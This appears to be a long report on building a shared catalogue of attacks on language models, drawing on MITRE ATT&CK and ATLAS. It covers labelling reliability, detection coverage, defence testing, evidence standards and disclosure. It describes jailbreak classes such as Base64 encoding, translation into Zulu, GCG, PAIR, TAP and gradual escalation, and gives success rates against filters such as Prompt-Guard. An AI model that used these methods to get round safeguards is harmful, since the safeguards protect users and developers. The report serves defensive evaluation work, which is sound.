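- FAR.AI's labellers reached a kappa of 0.80 on whether an answer counted as jailbroken.

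These values are weak evidence about attack classes. Deciding whether an answer contains usable instructions is a different task from deciding whether a request is a story or a claim of authority, and the first task usually has only two or three options.

People can agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the reasons. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) had nine reviewers judge 40 answers. Agreement on the final verdict, safe or unsafe, was 0.88. The verdict follows from two judgements, and agreement on these was lower, at 0.54 for whether the answer treated the harmful act as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gave real help. Attack classes record reasons of this kind, so agreement on them may well be closer to the lower figures.

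Damianakis and Psounis come closest to testing whether people apply attack classes alike. They had a language model label 8,663 prompt injections, and one of the two researchers labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. Comparing the two sets of labels gave an F1 of 0.97 for the six broad classes and 0.92 for the 34 techniques. This shows that a model can apply the rules much as their author does, but not whether two people who had no part in writing them would agree.

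There is also little material for testing definitions of multi-turn attacks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) notes that public collections of such dialogues rarely have labels for the attacker's techniques. The builders of a shared catalogue would probably have to collect their own test cases, with enough examples of each entry and enough borderline cases between entries. They should report how common each class is in the sample along with the kappa, because chance agreement depends on it.

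### Language models as labellers

A language model can label thousands of reports in the time a person takes to label a few. It does best with written rules and a short list of classes. In *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted reports of one kind of software flaw into six families, using detailed inclusion and exclusion criteria. It agreed with a researcher on 17 of 20 reports. All three disagreements were about the border between two families, which is the main source of ambiguity listed in the taxonomy, so clearer rules for that border might have helped both the researcher and the model.

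Results are much worse when the list is long and the text describes several actions at once. Ryan and colleagues asked seven open models to find ATT&CK techniques in single sentences. Of the labelled sentences, 40% contained more than one technique. The best of the seven models, DeepSeek-V2.5, reached an F1 of 0.22. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of all seven and would probably do better, but a builder should test their chosen model on the catalogue's own entries.

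Taking the majority answer from several models is a poor safeguard against error if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that the errors of more accurate models are more alike. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

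*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found a shared bias in a panel of three models used to label errors. Three people labelled the cause of the error in 97 cases where an AI judge had wrongly changed its verdict. Kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.57 to 0.70. The panel matched the people's final label in 74% of cases, with a kappa of 0.53. It identified 53 of the 59 cases in which the judge had accepted a claim too readily, but it labelled too many cases as fabrication, so its counts would overstate how common fabrication was.

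The same could happen with jailbreaks. Two models might both label every story that lasts for several messages as gradual escalation, even though the entry excludes stories in which the requests never escalate. High agreement between models therefore shows that they apply an entry consistently, but they may all be making the same mistake. To find such errors, two people who did not write the entries should label a random sample, including cases on which all the models agreed.

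## Measuring whether the classification improves defence

Even if analysts apply a class consistently, it may not help the people who build safeguards. To find out, a developer has to measure how well its defences work against each class and whether knowing the classes leads to better defences. The usual measure is coverage, the share of listed attacks that a defence detects or stops. ATT&CK's users have relied on coverage for years, often in a misleading form.

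### What a coverage chart counts

Security teams often show their coverage on a chart with one box for each ATT&CK technique. A box turns green when the team has a detection rule labelled with that technique. The box can look the same whether the team has one rule that looks for a particular file name or a set of rules that would catch almost any intruder using the technique.

Virkud and colleagues warn against reading such charts as "99% Coverage = 99% Secure". They found 37 threats, such as particular kinds of malware, that at least two sets of detection rules named explicitly. In some cases, vendors had labelled rules that detected the same behaviour with different techniques, and each label was defensible. One product's chart can therefore have an empty box where another's is green, although both products catch the malware. A consultant comparing the charts might advise a company that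 has the first product to buy the second for detection it already has.

No product can cover every technique either. Virkud and colleagues found 53 of 191 techniques for which none of the three commercial products had a rule. To detect some of these, a vendor would need to know how the customer's network is set up. The researchers concluded that coverage is a poor measure of what a product can detect, and discussions with one of the vendors supported this.

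Detection rules can also stop working while keeping their labels. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports on research that found 47% of 14,652 detections needed fixing. The research also found gaps in one in three relevant ATT&CK techniques.

Counting the rules for each technique gives a little more information. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) does this for four public collections of rules. But ten rules for one technique may all detect the same tool, and an intruder who uses a different tool would avoid all ten.

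### MITRE's count of implementations

In September 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense published a more demanding measure in *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026). It divides techniques into "implementations", which are ways of carrying out the same technique that differ in the attacker's steps and in how those steps interact with the system.

Her example is an intruder who creates a scheduled task, an instruction for Windows to run a program at a certain time. The intruder can use the scripting tool PowerShell, a command-line program, a task definition in a file, or a direct change to the Registry, where Windows stores its settings. These methods produce the same result but leave different traces, so a rule that monitors only the command-line program would miss a direct change to the Registry.

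An implementation is narrower than a technique but broader than one group's procedure. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, the company's implementation coverage is 2/8, though an ordinary chart would mark the technique as covered.

To compile its list of implementations, the centre used a language model to break ATT&CK's descriptions and the tests in Atomic Red Team into steps. Feffer gives no error rate for the model, and errors could change the score. For example, if the model listed one method twice, the total would be nine and the same rules would score 2/9.

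Feffer also measures the quality of the signals that rules rely on, in two parts. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or manipulate a signal. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025) ranks it on five levels, from weakest to strongest:

1. Short-lived values, such as a file name, that the attacker can change cheaply.
2. Signals that come from a tool the attacker brings along.
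3. Signals that come from a tool already present on the system.
4. Signals that are essential to some implementations of the technique.
5. Signals that are essential to the technique itself.

Precision is how well a signal separates malicious activity from normal activity. A robust signal may be imprecise. For example, a rule that flags every new scheduled task is hard for an intruder to avoid, but it also flags the tasks administrators create as part of their work. A rule that matches the name of a known malicious file will raise few false alarms, but an intruder can evade it by renaming the file.

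The centre's Detection Coverage Calculator automatically computes robustness, precision and implementation coverage. It reads rules written in Sigma, an open format, and compares what they look for with the list of implementations. Its results are predictions of what the rules would detect, because it does not carry out attacks.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* is a case study of 144 Sigma rules for Windows security logs. It concludes that ATT&CK labels alone do not show how deep or good a company's coverage is. This agrees with what Virkud and colleagues found independently using different methods.

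### Counting variants of a jailbreak

A developer can make the same count for a class of jailbreaks. Suppose the developer knows eight variants of encoded text and its filter stops two. The filter's coverage is 2/8, or 25%. If those two variants make up 90% of the attempts the developer has observed, the filter stops 90% of current attacks of this kind.

Both figures are correct. The 90% describes the filter's effect on current attackers. The 25% is more relevant to a determined attacker, who can still use six of the eight variants and will succeed within three tries, even without knowing which variants the filter stops. If the filter stopped seven of the eight, the attacker might need eight tries, and account monitoring could detect the series of blocked messages.

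The 25% also depends on how finely the developer divides the class. If it merged the six open variants into two broader ones, coverage would rise from 2/8 to 2/4 even though the filter had not changed. The list contains only known variants, so a score of 8/8 would not prove that the filter stops every encoding. Two developers can compare their coverage only if they use the same list. That list could be part of a shared set of tests, so the catalogue would not need an entry for every cipher.

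MITRE's calculator would not work on most safeguards for language models, because they contain no written rules for it to read. The developer has to run the attacks instead. The developer also has to decide what "stops" means, because a classifier may block one message and miss a slightly different one. For example, a variant could count as covered if the filter blocks at least 95 of 100 different messages that use it, while blocking no more than an agreed share of harmless requests. The limit on harmless requests is needed because a filter that blocked everything would otherwise have perfect coverage.

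MITRE's levels of robustness are easier to adapt. A filter that recognises the exact wording of a published jailbreak would be at the lowest level, since anyone can reword the text. A filter that recognises dangerous content in the model's answer would be near the top, because every successful jailbreak has to produce that content. It would not be at the very top, since an attacker can ask for the answer in a disguised form.

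### Adding a taxonomy to a detector's instructions

Coverage measures a defence but does not show whether the classification helped anyone build it. *Guarding the Guardrails* tests this more directly. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. The students had nine tasks, including eliciting biased statements, obtaining harmful information and making the model reveal a hidden word. They produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and 185 of the attacks (14%) succeeded.

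The researchers labelled the conversations using a taxonomy with seven families of techniques. Most conversations received several labels, so the rows in the table overlap.

| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Supplies false premises or bad examples, or escalates gradually | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role or a fictional setting | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
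| Persuasion | Uses argument, authority, emotion or pressure | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracts the model with complicated or excessive material | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets another goal against the safety rules | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Pretends that the model is in a special, unrestricted mode | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the text of the request | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
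| Automatic attacks | Uses trigger texts that a program found earlier | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | Asks directly | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

"Data poisoning" usually means tampering with a model's training data, but here the attacker manipulates only the conversation.

Every family did better than asking directly, but the differences between the families are hard to interpret because the students chose their own techniques and some tasks were much easier than others. Attempts to get round an arbitrary restriction in the system instructions, for example, succeeded 48% of the time. Any family that students used often for that task would look more effective than it was.

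A family's overall success rate can also hide differences between its techniques. When students used only gradual escalation, they succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations (33%), about twice the rate for the data poisoning family as a whole. The sample is small, but the result supports giving gradual escalation its own entry.

The researchers then tested whether the taxonomy helped GPT-5 detect jailbreaks. They showed it the user's messages from 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak, once without the taxonomy and once with the taxonomy in its instructions. GPT-5 recognised 60 attacks (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it. It recognised 13 attacks only with the taxonomy and two only without it, and missed 18 both times. If the taxonomy had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

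The improvement is therefore probably real for these conversations, but its cause is unclear, and so is its effect on false alarms. All 91 cases were attacks, so a detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The taxonomy may have made GPT-5 more likely to label any conversation a jailbreak, in which case it would also flag more harmless ones. The researchers had also refined the taxonomy using attacks from the same challenge, which could make it fit these cases unusually well.

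A second test suggests that correct classification does not explain why GPT-5 detected more attacks. The researchers asked it to name the techniques in each conversation and measured recall, the share of the correct labels it found. With the taxonomy, recall rose only from 22% to 26% for the seven families and from 17% to 23% for the most specific techniques.

A better experiment would add harmless conversations, including stories and translations. It would also add a third set of instructions, which could be as long as the taxonomy and warn about jailbreaks in general without naming any classes. If GPT-5 did as well with the general warning as with the taxonomy, the developer would not need the classes for this purpose.

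### Attack classes against eight defences

For a classification to help engineers choose defences, attacks in the same class should respond to the same defences. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the data to check this. They tested 17 jailbreak methods on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions from 16 categories, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. They then tested 16 of the methods against eight defences, ranging from a safety reminder in the prompt to separate classifiers.

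Their taxonomy has six classes, mostly based on how the attacker obtains the prompt:

- Human-based: the attacker copies a well-known jailbreak from the internet.
- Obfuscation-based: the attacker disguises the question, for example through encoding or translation.
- Heuristic-based: a program varies prompts at random or by similar search methods, usually starting from known jailbreaks.
- Feedback-based: a program improves the prompt using the model's answers or internal calculations.
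- Fine-tuning-based: the attacker trains a separate model to write jailbreaks.
- Generation-parameter-based: the attacker leaves the question unchanged and alters the settings with which the model produces its answer.

The next table gives average success rates for three of these classes. The perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta, checks the user's message for jailbreaks.

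| Class | Attack | No added defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Base64 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 2% |
| Obfuscation | Combination (Base64 with other tricks) | 28% | 28% | 28% | 6% |
| Obfuscation | Zulu (translation into Zulu) | 30% | 4% | 29% | 4% |
| Obfuscation | DrAttack (harmless-looking synonyms) | 63% | 63% | 57% | 36% |
| Feedback | GCG | 57% | 9% | 12% | 2% |
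| Feedback | COLD | 45% | 45% | 39% | 17% |
| Feedback | PAIR | 64% | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| Feedback | TAP | 65% | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| Fine-tuning | MasterKey | 56% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | AdvPrompter | 34% | 34% | 29% | 4% |

An attack's class in this table is a poor guide to which defence will work against it. The perplexity filter stops most GCG attacks but has no effect on the other three feedback-based attacks. Prompt-Guard stops MasterKey completely but hardly affects AdvPrompter, although both attacks use a specially trained model.

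A different property, whether an attack builds on known jailbreaks, predicts Prompt-Guard's results much better. Seven of the 16 attacks copy or adapt known jailbreaks, including all the human-based and heuristic-based attacks and MasterKey. Prompt-Guard reduced each of them to 1% or less. Of the other nine attacks, it substantially reduced only GCG. Chu and colleagues explain that prompts derived from the same few originals resemble one another and differ from normal requests, so a defence can easily recognise them.

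The results also give some support to the draft ATLAS entries, which sort prompts by form. The perplexity filter works against translation into Zulu but not against Base64, which is a reason to put translated and encoded text in separate entries. It also works against GCG, whose meaningless strings would have their own entry. But the study includes only one or two attacks from each of these classes, and a pattern found after seeing the results needs checking on new attacks.

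The percentages don't show how well attacks or defences would work on current products, because the models are old and several are small. The table also doesn't show how many harmless requests the eight defences would block together, which might be too many for a developer to use all eight at once.

### Comparing safety before and after an attack

An attack's success rate can include questions that the model would have answered without the attack. In the experiments by Chu and colleagues, asking the forbidden questions directly worked 42% of the time on average. The rate was 3% for questions about illegal activities and 86% for questions about political activities. Encoding the questions in Base64 worked less often than asking them directly, probably because many of the models could not read Base64 well.

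MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, measures how much jailbreaks reduce a model's safety by testing each model twice. Maple and colleagues describe the method in version 0.7 of its jailbreak benchmark, published in February 2026. Evaluators first give the model ordinary hazardous prompts and grade the safety of its answers. They then apply jailbreak techniques to the same prompts, test the model again, and compare the grades. The loss of safety is called the resilience gap. For instance, if a model answered safely 95% of the time before the attacks and 75% under attack, the gap would be 20 percentage points.

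A model that is unsafe from the start can have a small gap because it has little safety to lose, so the gap has to be read together with the first grade.

Version 0.7 sorts prompts by mechanism and assigns each one to a single class. It covers direct attempts to override the rules, rewording that preserves the meaning, encodings and unusual formats, and prompts that combine or reorder several instructions. It excludes attacks over several turns and attacks in other languages, so it would not cover the jailbreak that combined a slow approach, a story and a rare language.

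The classes are useful because the mix of attacks in a test can change the overall success rate even when the model stays the same. Suppose encoded prompts succeed against a model 50% of the time and stories 10% of the time. A test with 80 encoded prompts and 20 stories would give an overall success rate of 42%. If a test a year later used 20 encoded prompts and 80 stories, the rate would be 18%, and the model would appear to have improved. Separate results for each class would show that nothing had changed. Maple and colleagues plan to report results by mechanism for this reason.

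They have not yet published comparative results because they do not know how reliable their automatic judges are for each kind of attack. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40% of encoded prompts and 40% of stories. If the judge recognises 95% of the harmful answers to stories but only 70% of those to encoded prompts, the measured success rates will be 38% and 28%. The model would seem better at resisting encoded prompts, although the difference comes entirely from the judge's errors. Evaluators therefore need people to label a sample of answers for every class of attack.

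### Testing on a class the detector has not seen

A detector may do well on a class of attack only because it was trained on examples of that class. A stronger test is to leave a class out of the training data and check whether the detector still recognises it. The same test could settle whether ATLAS's jailbreak entry needs dividing. None of the three studies includes it. Giarrusso and colleagues had too few conversations to train a detector, Chu and colleagues used ready-made defences, and MLCommons is still preparing its benchmark.

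With the seven draft entries for prompts, the test could work as follows:

1. Collect attacks from each class that all ask for the same set of forbidden help, and harmless requests that take the same forms.
2. Train one detector on all seven classes, and seven more that each leave out a different class. Give every detector the same number of examples.
3. Set all eight detectors to block the same share of harmless requests.
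4. Test each of the seven on new attacks from the class it has not seen, and compare the result with that of the detector trained on everything.
5. Repeat the procedure with seven random groups of attacks in place of the classes.

The random groups show how much a detector loses when any batch of attacks is left out of its training. Suppose a detector trained on all the classes stops 92% of translated attacks, and one trained without translated attacks stops 55%, a loss of 37 percentage points. If leaving out a random group lowers the rate by only 4 points, detectors need examples of translated text in particular, and the entry is useful to the people who train them. If the two losses are about the same, the entry makes no difference to detection.

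The same procedure could compare rival taxonomies. The taxonomy whose classes cause larger losses than random groups of the same size divides the attacks in a way that matters more for detection.

When experimenters leave a class of attack out of the training data, they have to remove every attack that contains any element of that class, including combined attacks. If the missing class is translation, for example, a story written in a rare language would still expose the detector to translated text, even if it was filed under stories. The experimenters can then test the combined attacks separately.

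Such a test might find that Prompt-Guard recognises little beyond the kinds of prompt it was trained on. It stopped nearly all the attacks derived from known jailbreaks but let most of the others through. Chu and colleagues did not control its training data, however, so their experiment cannot show whether training explains the difference.

### If the classes do not predict which defence works

If a proper test found that the draft classes predict a defence's results no better than random groups do, engineers should stop using them to decide which defence to build next. They could look for another property that does predict the results, such as similarity to known jailbreaks. Similarity would suit a catalogue because anyone with the transcript can measure it. However, the measurement would need a date, since a new prompt may be well known by next year.

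The classes could still be worth keeping for incident analysts and evaluators, who do not need one filter to work against every attack in a class. The catalogue would have to drop any claim that a defence works against a whole class, and link defences to individual test results instead.

A negative result would also weaken the case for fine distinctions. Two of MITRE's six tests for a separate entry concern detection and mitigation. If encoded and translated text needed the same defences, the other reasons for separating them might not justify the extra work for analysts.

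Chu and colleagues' results do not support so strong a conclusion. Their classes mostly describe how someone produced the prompt, and similar methods can produce very different texts. GCG produces strings of meaningless characters and PAIR produces readable requests, so a text filter unsurprisingly treats them differently. Their study is evidence against sorting attacks by production method for choosing a filter, but it does not show how well sorting by form would work.

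### Attackers who adapt

A test with a fixed set of attacks can overstate how safe a model is, because real attackers change their methods when they fail. A developer can train its model to refuse every prompt in the set, and the measured success rate of the attacks will fall to zero while new prompts continue to work.

Chu and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, show how large the error can be. Three famous jailbreaks from the internet never succeeded against it, so an evaluator who tested only those would have called the model secure. But TAP, which rewrites its prompts based on the model's answers, succeeded 43% of the time, and the most effective attack succeeded 55% of the time. Asking directly worked 39% of the time, so adding a famous jailbreak made the model refuse questions it would otherwise have answered, apparently because it had learned to recognise the jailbreaks.

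Attackers also respond to new filters. In the earlier example, a filter stops 90% of current attempts, so out of 1,000 attempts by different people, it would stop 900 and let 100 through. If half of the 900 people who were stopped try again with one of the six open variants, another 450 will succeed. The filter will then have prevented 450 successes instead of 900.

Even the results for adaptive attacks in Chu and colleagues' study may understate the danger. PAIR and TAP still succeeded 16% and 19% of the time against all eight defences together, but Chu and colleagues limited them to 50 changes per question. A patient attacker could continue for longer and also study how the defences work.

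The objection is right about what a fixed test can prove. The attack success rate it measures is best read as a minimum, because attackers can use the listed attacks and may find better ones. Fixed tests are still useful for comparing two versions of a filter, because both versions face the same attacks. Keeping the prompts confidential keeps them useful for longer. MLCommons recommends restricting access to its test material to prevent misuse, which also makes it harder for developers to train their models on the exact prompts.

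To estimate safety against a determined attacker, evaluators can measure how much effort it takes to break the model. FAR.AI's leaderboard does this in dollars. A developer can't tell from a single price what to repair, but a classification can help. Evaluators could tell a red team which classes the defence already covers, give it a fixed budget, and record the cost and class of its first success. After the developer strengthens the defence against that class, a new team repeats the test. If the new team breaks the model for about the same money using a neighbouring class, the repair has only redirected attackers. A cost several times higher means the developer has made the model harder to break by any route the team could find.

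## Admitting new entries and keeping the list current

When a red team gets past a model's safeguards with a method that no entry covers, the organisation that decides on changes to the catalogue (the steward) can add an entry, extend an existing one or wait for more evidence. Waiting leaves defenders without a name for the attack. But if the steward adds an entry too early, evaluators will spend time testing for the method and analysts will spend time looking for it, even if no attacker ever uses it.

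### Two scales of evidence

ATT&CK's four grades depend on what sources report about a technique's real use, while ATLAS grades a technique by the setting in which it worked. MITRE added a "technique maturity" field to ATLAS in September 2025. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

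The table applies both scales to a single jailbreak method as the evidence for it improves.

| Evidence | ATT&CK's grade | ATLAS's label |
|---|---|---|
| A paper describes successes against a small research model | Unreported | Feasible |
| A red team gets past the safeguards of a realistic product | Unreported | Demonstrated |
| Developers probably see misuse but cannot share the evidence | Underreported | No clear equivalent |
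| The method is public, and a developer has confirmed misuse in confidence | Reported, non-public | Realized |
| A developer publishes a case of misuse | Reported | Realized |

ATT&CK's scale groups the first two rows together, although a success against a product with working filters is much stronger evidence than one against a bare research model. ATLAS's scale separates them but does not show whether outsiders can check a claim of real use. A catalogue of jailbreaks needs both distinctions, because most of the evidence of misuse is in developers' private logs. It could use ATLAS's three labels unchanged and add a second field for whether the evidence is public.

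Neither scale accounts for time. A jailbreak that criminals used in 2023 stays "realized" permanently, even if every current model refuses it. Each entry should therefore also give the date of the latest known success and the model it worked on.

### What each kind of source leaves out

Researchers get papers published by describing new methods. A study showing that an old jailbreak still works on this year's models would be useful to a steward but hard to publish. Papers also borrow from one another, so a steward who counted them could mistake five variations on one idea for five independent discoveries.

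Red teams have a fixed budget, so they tend to stop at the first route that succeeds. They also lose nothing if the developer's monitoring detects them, whereas a criminal may lose an account, so a method that needs hundreds of blocked attempts will look more practical in a red team's report than it is. MITRE (2020) values red teams for knowing how attackers can carry out a technique, but warns that they may not see what real intruders do.

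Developers see real misuse, but only what their monitoring catches, and they publish little of it. Their reports may also omit the method of misuse, as Anthropic's study of banned accounts did.

Pooling data anonymously could encourage developers to share more. In the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's Sightings Ecosystem project, organisations anonymously contribute records of the ATT&CK techniques they have detected. AI developers could likewise report how often they saw each class of jailbreak, without disclosing prompts or customers' details. Their anonymity would be weaker, though, because there are so few large AI developers that readers might guess which one a figure came from.

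Security companies also have a bias, since they profit from concern about the threats their products address. The September 2025 release of ATLAS added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about AI agents. MITRE developed these entries with Zenity, a company that sells protection for AI agents. Zenity's involvement is no reason to reject the entries, since its customers probably do face these attacks, but a steward should look for evidence from someone who does not sell protection against them.

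MITRE asks six questions to judge a source of reports on real intrusions. Is it consistent with itself and with other sources? Has it been reliable before? Do analysts widely use and respect it? Does it contain spelling or grammatical errors? Is its method sound, and does it state its evidence and gaps? Do other sources confirm it? The question about spelling and grammar is now of little use because anyone can have a language model correct a text. For jailbreaks, a steward should instead ask whether a person checked that the answers really contained the forbidden help.

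### A minimum for a jailbreak entry

A method should need evidence that it works before it gets a permanent number. A reasonable minimum would be a success against a named, current model with its usual safeguards on. The report should state the date, the number of attempts and how the answers were judged. Someone other than the method's inventors should then repeat it, preferably on another developer's model. A confirmed case of misuse could replace the repetition.

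This rule would need an exception for modified models, since an attacker with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. For those models, the evidence would be a comparison of the model's answers before and after the modification.

The steward should not require the attacker to be identified, because someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through a throwaway account will seldom have a name that analysts can track. ATT&CK relies heavily on reports about named groups, but MITRE also accepts activity that nobody has linked to a group as justification for a technique. It also relaxed its criteria for Mac and Linux computers because analysts reported far fewer intrusions on them than on Windows. For Mac and Linux, it can use general reports of misuse if the behaviour resembles that of established groups.

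Methods that fall short of the minimum could go on a public list of candidates with temporary numbers. Researchers could then refer to a new method while others try to repeat it. Candidates that nobody repeats within a year would drop off the list.

Contributors also need to know which entries are already being worked on. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises people to get in touch before spending much time on a new ATT&CK entry, because MITRE may already be working on it. A list of candidate entries that contributors can see would make many of these enquiries unnecessary.

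### What to publish and what to withhold

A public entry has to let defenders recognise the attack, test for it and decide how urgent it is. An entry on translated text, for example, must give the definition, the safeguards that failed, the models and dates, the strength of the evidence and the results of any defence. Defenders do not need a working prompt, the exact string of characters that a search program found, or the forbidden answer. MITRE similarly says that when victims do not report an intrusion, the technique can often be separated from sensitive details.

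An entry could also include a harmless test that shows an engineer how the method works. In the experiment at Sapienza University, for example, one of the students' tasks was to make the model reveal a hidden word.

An entry is harder to publish safely when one detail reveals most of the attack. For example, naming a language that one developer's filter handles badly would give readers nearly everything they need to bypass the filter. The steward could publish the class of attack immediately, share the language privately with developers, and add it to the entry later. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A fixed deadline like this suits jailbreaks better than waiting for a complete fix, which may never come.

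### Reporting flaws in AI models

An outside researcher who finds a jailbreak can report it to the developer, submit it to a bounty programme such as 0DIN, or publish it. Reporting channels differ between developers, as Gleave complained. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange reports, but a researcher outside those companies cannot see whether a report reached the other developers whose models may have the same weakness.

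Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would report flaws in AI systems on a standard form. Developers would run broad reporting programmes and promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. A shared coordination service would pass each report to everyone it might concern. The form could also include a field for the attack class, which the service could use to find earlier reports of the same method.

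Discussion in 2026 has shifted more towards severity, and Anthropic and its partners are drafting a severity scale. That scale could have helped in the dispute over Fable 5, but it would not help two developers determine whether they had received the same jailbreak. For that, they need a shared attack class and an identifying number for each report.

### Whether a jailbreak can have a CVE number

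The CVE list already numbers individual flaws, and some people want to use it for jailbreaks. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. EchoLeak qualified easily because an outsider could use it to obtain private data from Microsoft's office assistant.

An ordinary jailbreak does not obviously do any of these things. The user receives text that the developer wanted to withhold, but other customers' data and the running of the service are unaffected. NIST's taxonomy supports this view by putting misuse in a separate category from attacks on privacy, integrity and availability. HiddenLayer instead places violations of content policy under integrity, and under that classification a jailbreak could meet the definition.

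There are also practical objections to using CVE records for jailbreaks. A CVE record identifies a product and usually the affected versions, but a developer can change a filter without changing the model's name, so the record might be out of date within a day. A jailbreak may also work on many companies' models, and a small change in wording can produce a new variant. If every variant had its own number, the list would fill with near-duplicates that nobody could fix one at a time.

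Supporters can answer that the CVE list has always contained flaws in products that customers cannot repair themselves, and that a public number makes a report harder for a developer to ignore. This is a good argument for a public number, but the number need not come from CVE. In April 2025 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on several developers' services. The note had a CERT/CC number and covered all the services.

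Much of the dispute comes from treating the attack and the flaw as the same thing. A filter that fails to decode a certain encoding before checking it is a flaw in one product. The product's owner can fix it, and it could reasonably have a CVE number if it has security consequences. A model's general tendency to go along with stories is a weakness shared by many products. Reports of product-specific flaws need a separate register, in which each case has its own number and refers to the relevant attack class.

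### Changing an entry without losing old labels

Once analysts start using an entry, the steward can no longer treat it as a draft, because every change affects labels in other people's databases. ATT&CK handles this with permanent numbers and a small set of rules, some from MITRE's 2020 design paper and others from the version 19 release notes.

| Change | What MITRE does | Effect on old labels |
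|---|---|---|
| Correcting a typing error or a link | Issues a patch and leaves the version number alone | None |
| Adding an example, a reference or advice on defence | Raises the minor version, for example from 1.0 to 1.1 | None |
| Changing the name or what the entry covers | Raises the major version, for example from 1.1 to 2.0 | Someone should check them |
| Replacing the entry with another | Revokes it and names the successor | A program can usually convert them |
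| Dropping the entry without a replacement | Deprecates it | They stay readable, but users have to choose a new label or none |
| Deleting the entry from the data | Lists it as a deletion | They refer to nothing |

Suppose MITRE published an ATLAS entry for translated text as version 1.0. Adding a filter that works against the attack would make the entry version 1.1. If MITRE then extended the definition to requests that mix two languages, the entry would become 2.0, and analysts would know to recheck old cases. MITRE raises the number only once per release, however many edits it makes in between.

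When MITRE revokes an entry, the data contains a "revoked-by" link from the old entry to its replacement. According to MITRE's *Relationship Types*, the link can only connect entries of the same type, so a program that follows it from a technique will reach another technique. MITRE used such a link when it moved Default Credentials under Insecure Credentials in April 2026.

Deprecation is for entries that are no longer worth tracking. They disappear from the main website but remain in the data, so they can be restored. In October 2026 MITRE restored a technique for mobile phones, Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, that had last appeared in version 11. A jailbreak could easily return in the same way, because a new company's first model may be vulnerable to an old trick even after another developer has trained its models to refuse it.

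MITRE also publishes the changes between releases, both as a readable page and as a file that programs can process. The page shows the old and new value of each changed field, including minor changes such as an added contributor's name. A company can compare the file with its own labels and review only the entries that changed.

The data format needs its own version number because a format change can stop a program from reading any of the entries. MITRE's *Archived Changelog* records no changes to the ATT&CK data model in three successive releases, from April 2024 to April 2025. Version 18 then replaced the detection texts and deprecated the entry type called data sources. At a conference in the month of that release, ATT&CK's lead, Adam Pennington, warned that these changes were the "most likely to break your products".

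### The split of Defense Evasion

The next release, version 19 of 28 April 2026, was also disruptive because it split the tactic Defense Evasion in two. Cat Self, who is responsible for the Mac and Linux parts of ATT&CK, had explained the plan at the same conference in October 2025. D3 Security, which sells software to security teams, reports on her talk in *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*.

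The tactic had grown to more than 45 techniques and become a "dumping ground". Self's main objection was that a tactic is supposed to be an immediate goal, whereas intruders try to evade defences throughout an attack.

The tactic also combined two kinds of behaviour that call for different responses. An intruder may disguise a malicious program as a normal one, which leaves the security tools working but requires the analyst to find the anomaly. An intruder may also switch the tools off, and the warning sign can then be that a computer has stopped reporting. MITRE now separates these behaviours into two tactics. Stealth covers hiding without modifying security controls, and Defense Impairment, which has 18 techniques, covers direct interference with those controls.

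The border between Stealth and Defense Impairment is usually clear. For example, deleting the history of typed commands belongs to Stealth, while preventing the computer from recording them belongs to Defense Impairment. But the technique Exploitation for Stealth includes "suppressing logging", which the definition of Stealth seems to exclude. According to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), MITRE accepts that some techniques belong to both tactics.

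MITRE consulted users before the change and published a map of the proposed moves, and Self apologised in advance for the disruption. The final version differs from the plan in several places. Self had proposed deleting Modify Registry, because intruders nearly always change the Windows Registry as a means to something else, but it was kept under Defense Impairment. The plan would also have ended the link between evasion and BITS Jobs, a technique that misuses a Windows file-transfer service, but BITS Jobs is now under Stealth. These reversals suggest that the consultation affected the outcome, though the available accounts do not explain them.

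MITRE gave Stealth the identifier TA0005, which had belonged to Defense Evasion, and gave Defense Impairment a new one, TA0112. MITRE had been looking for the least disruptive way to make the change, and reusing the number kept searches and automatic responses that referred to TA0005 working on the day of the release.

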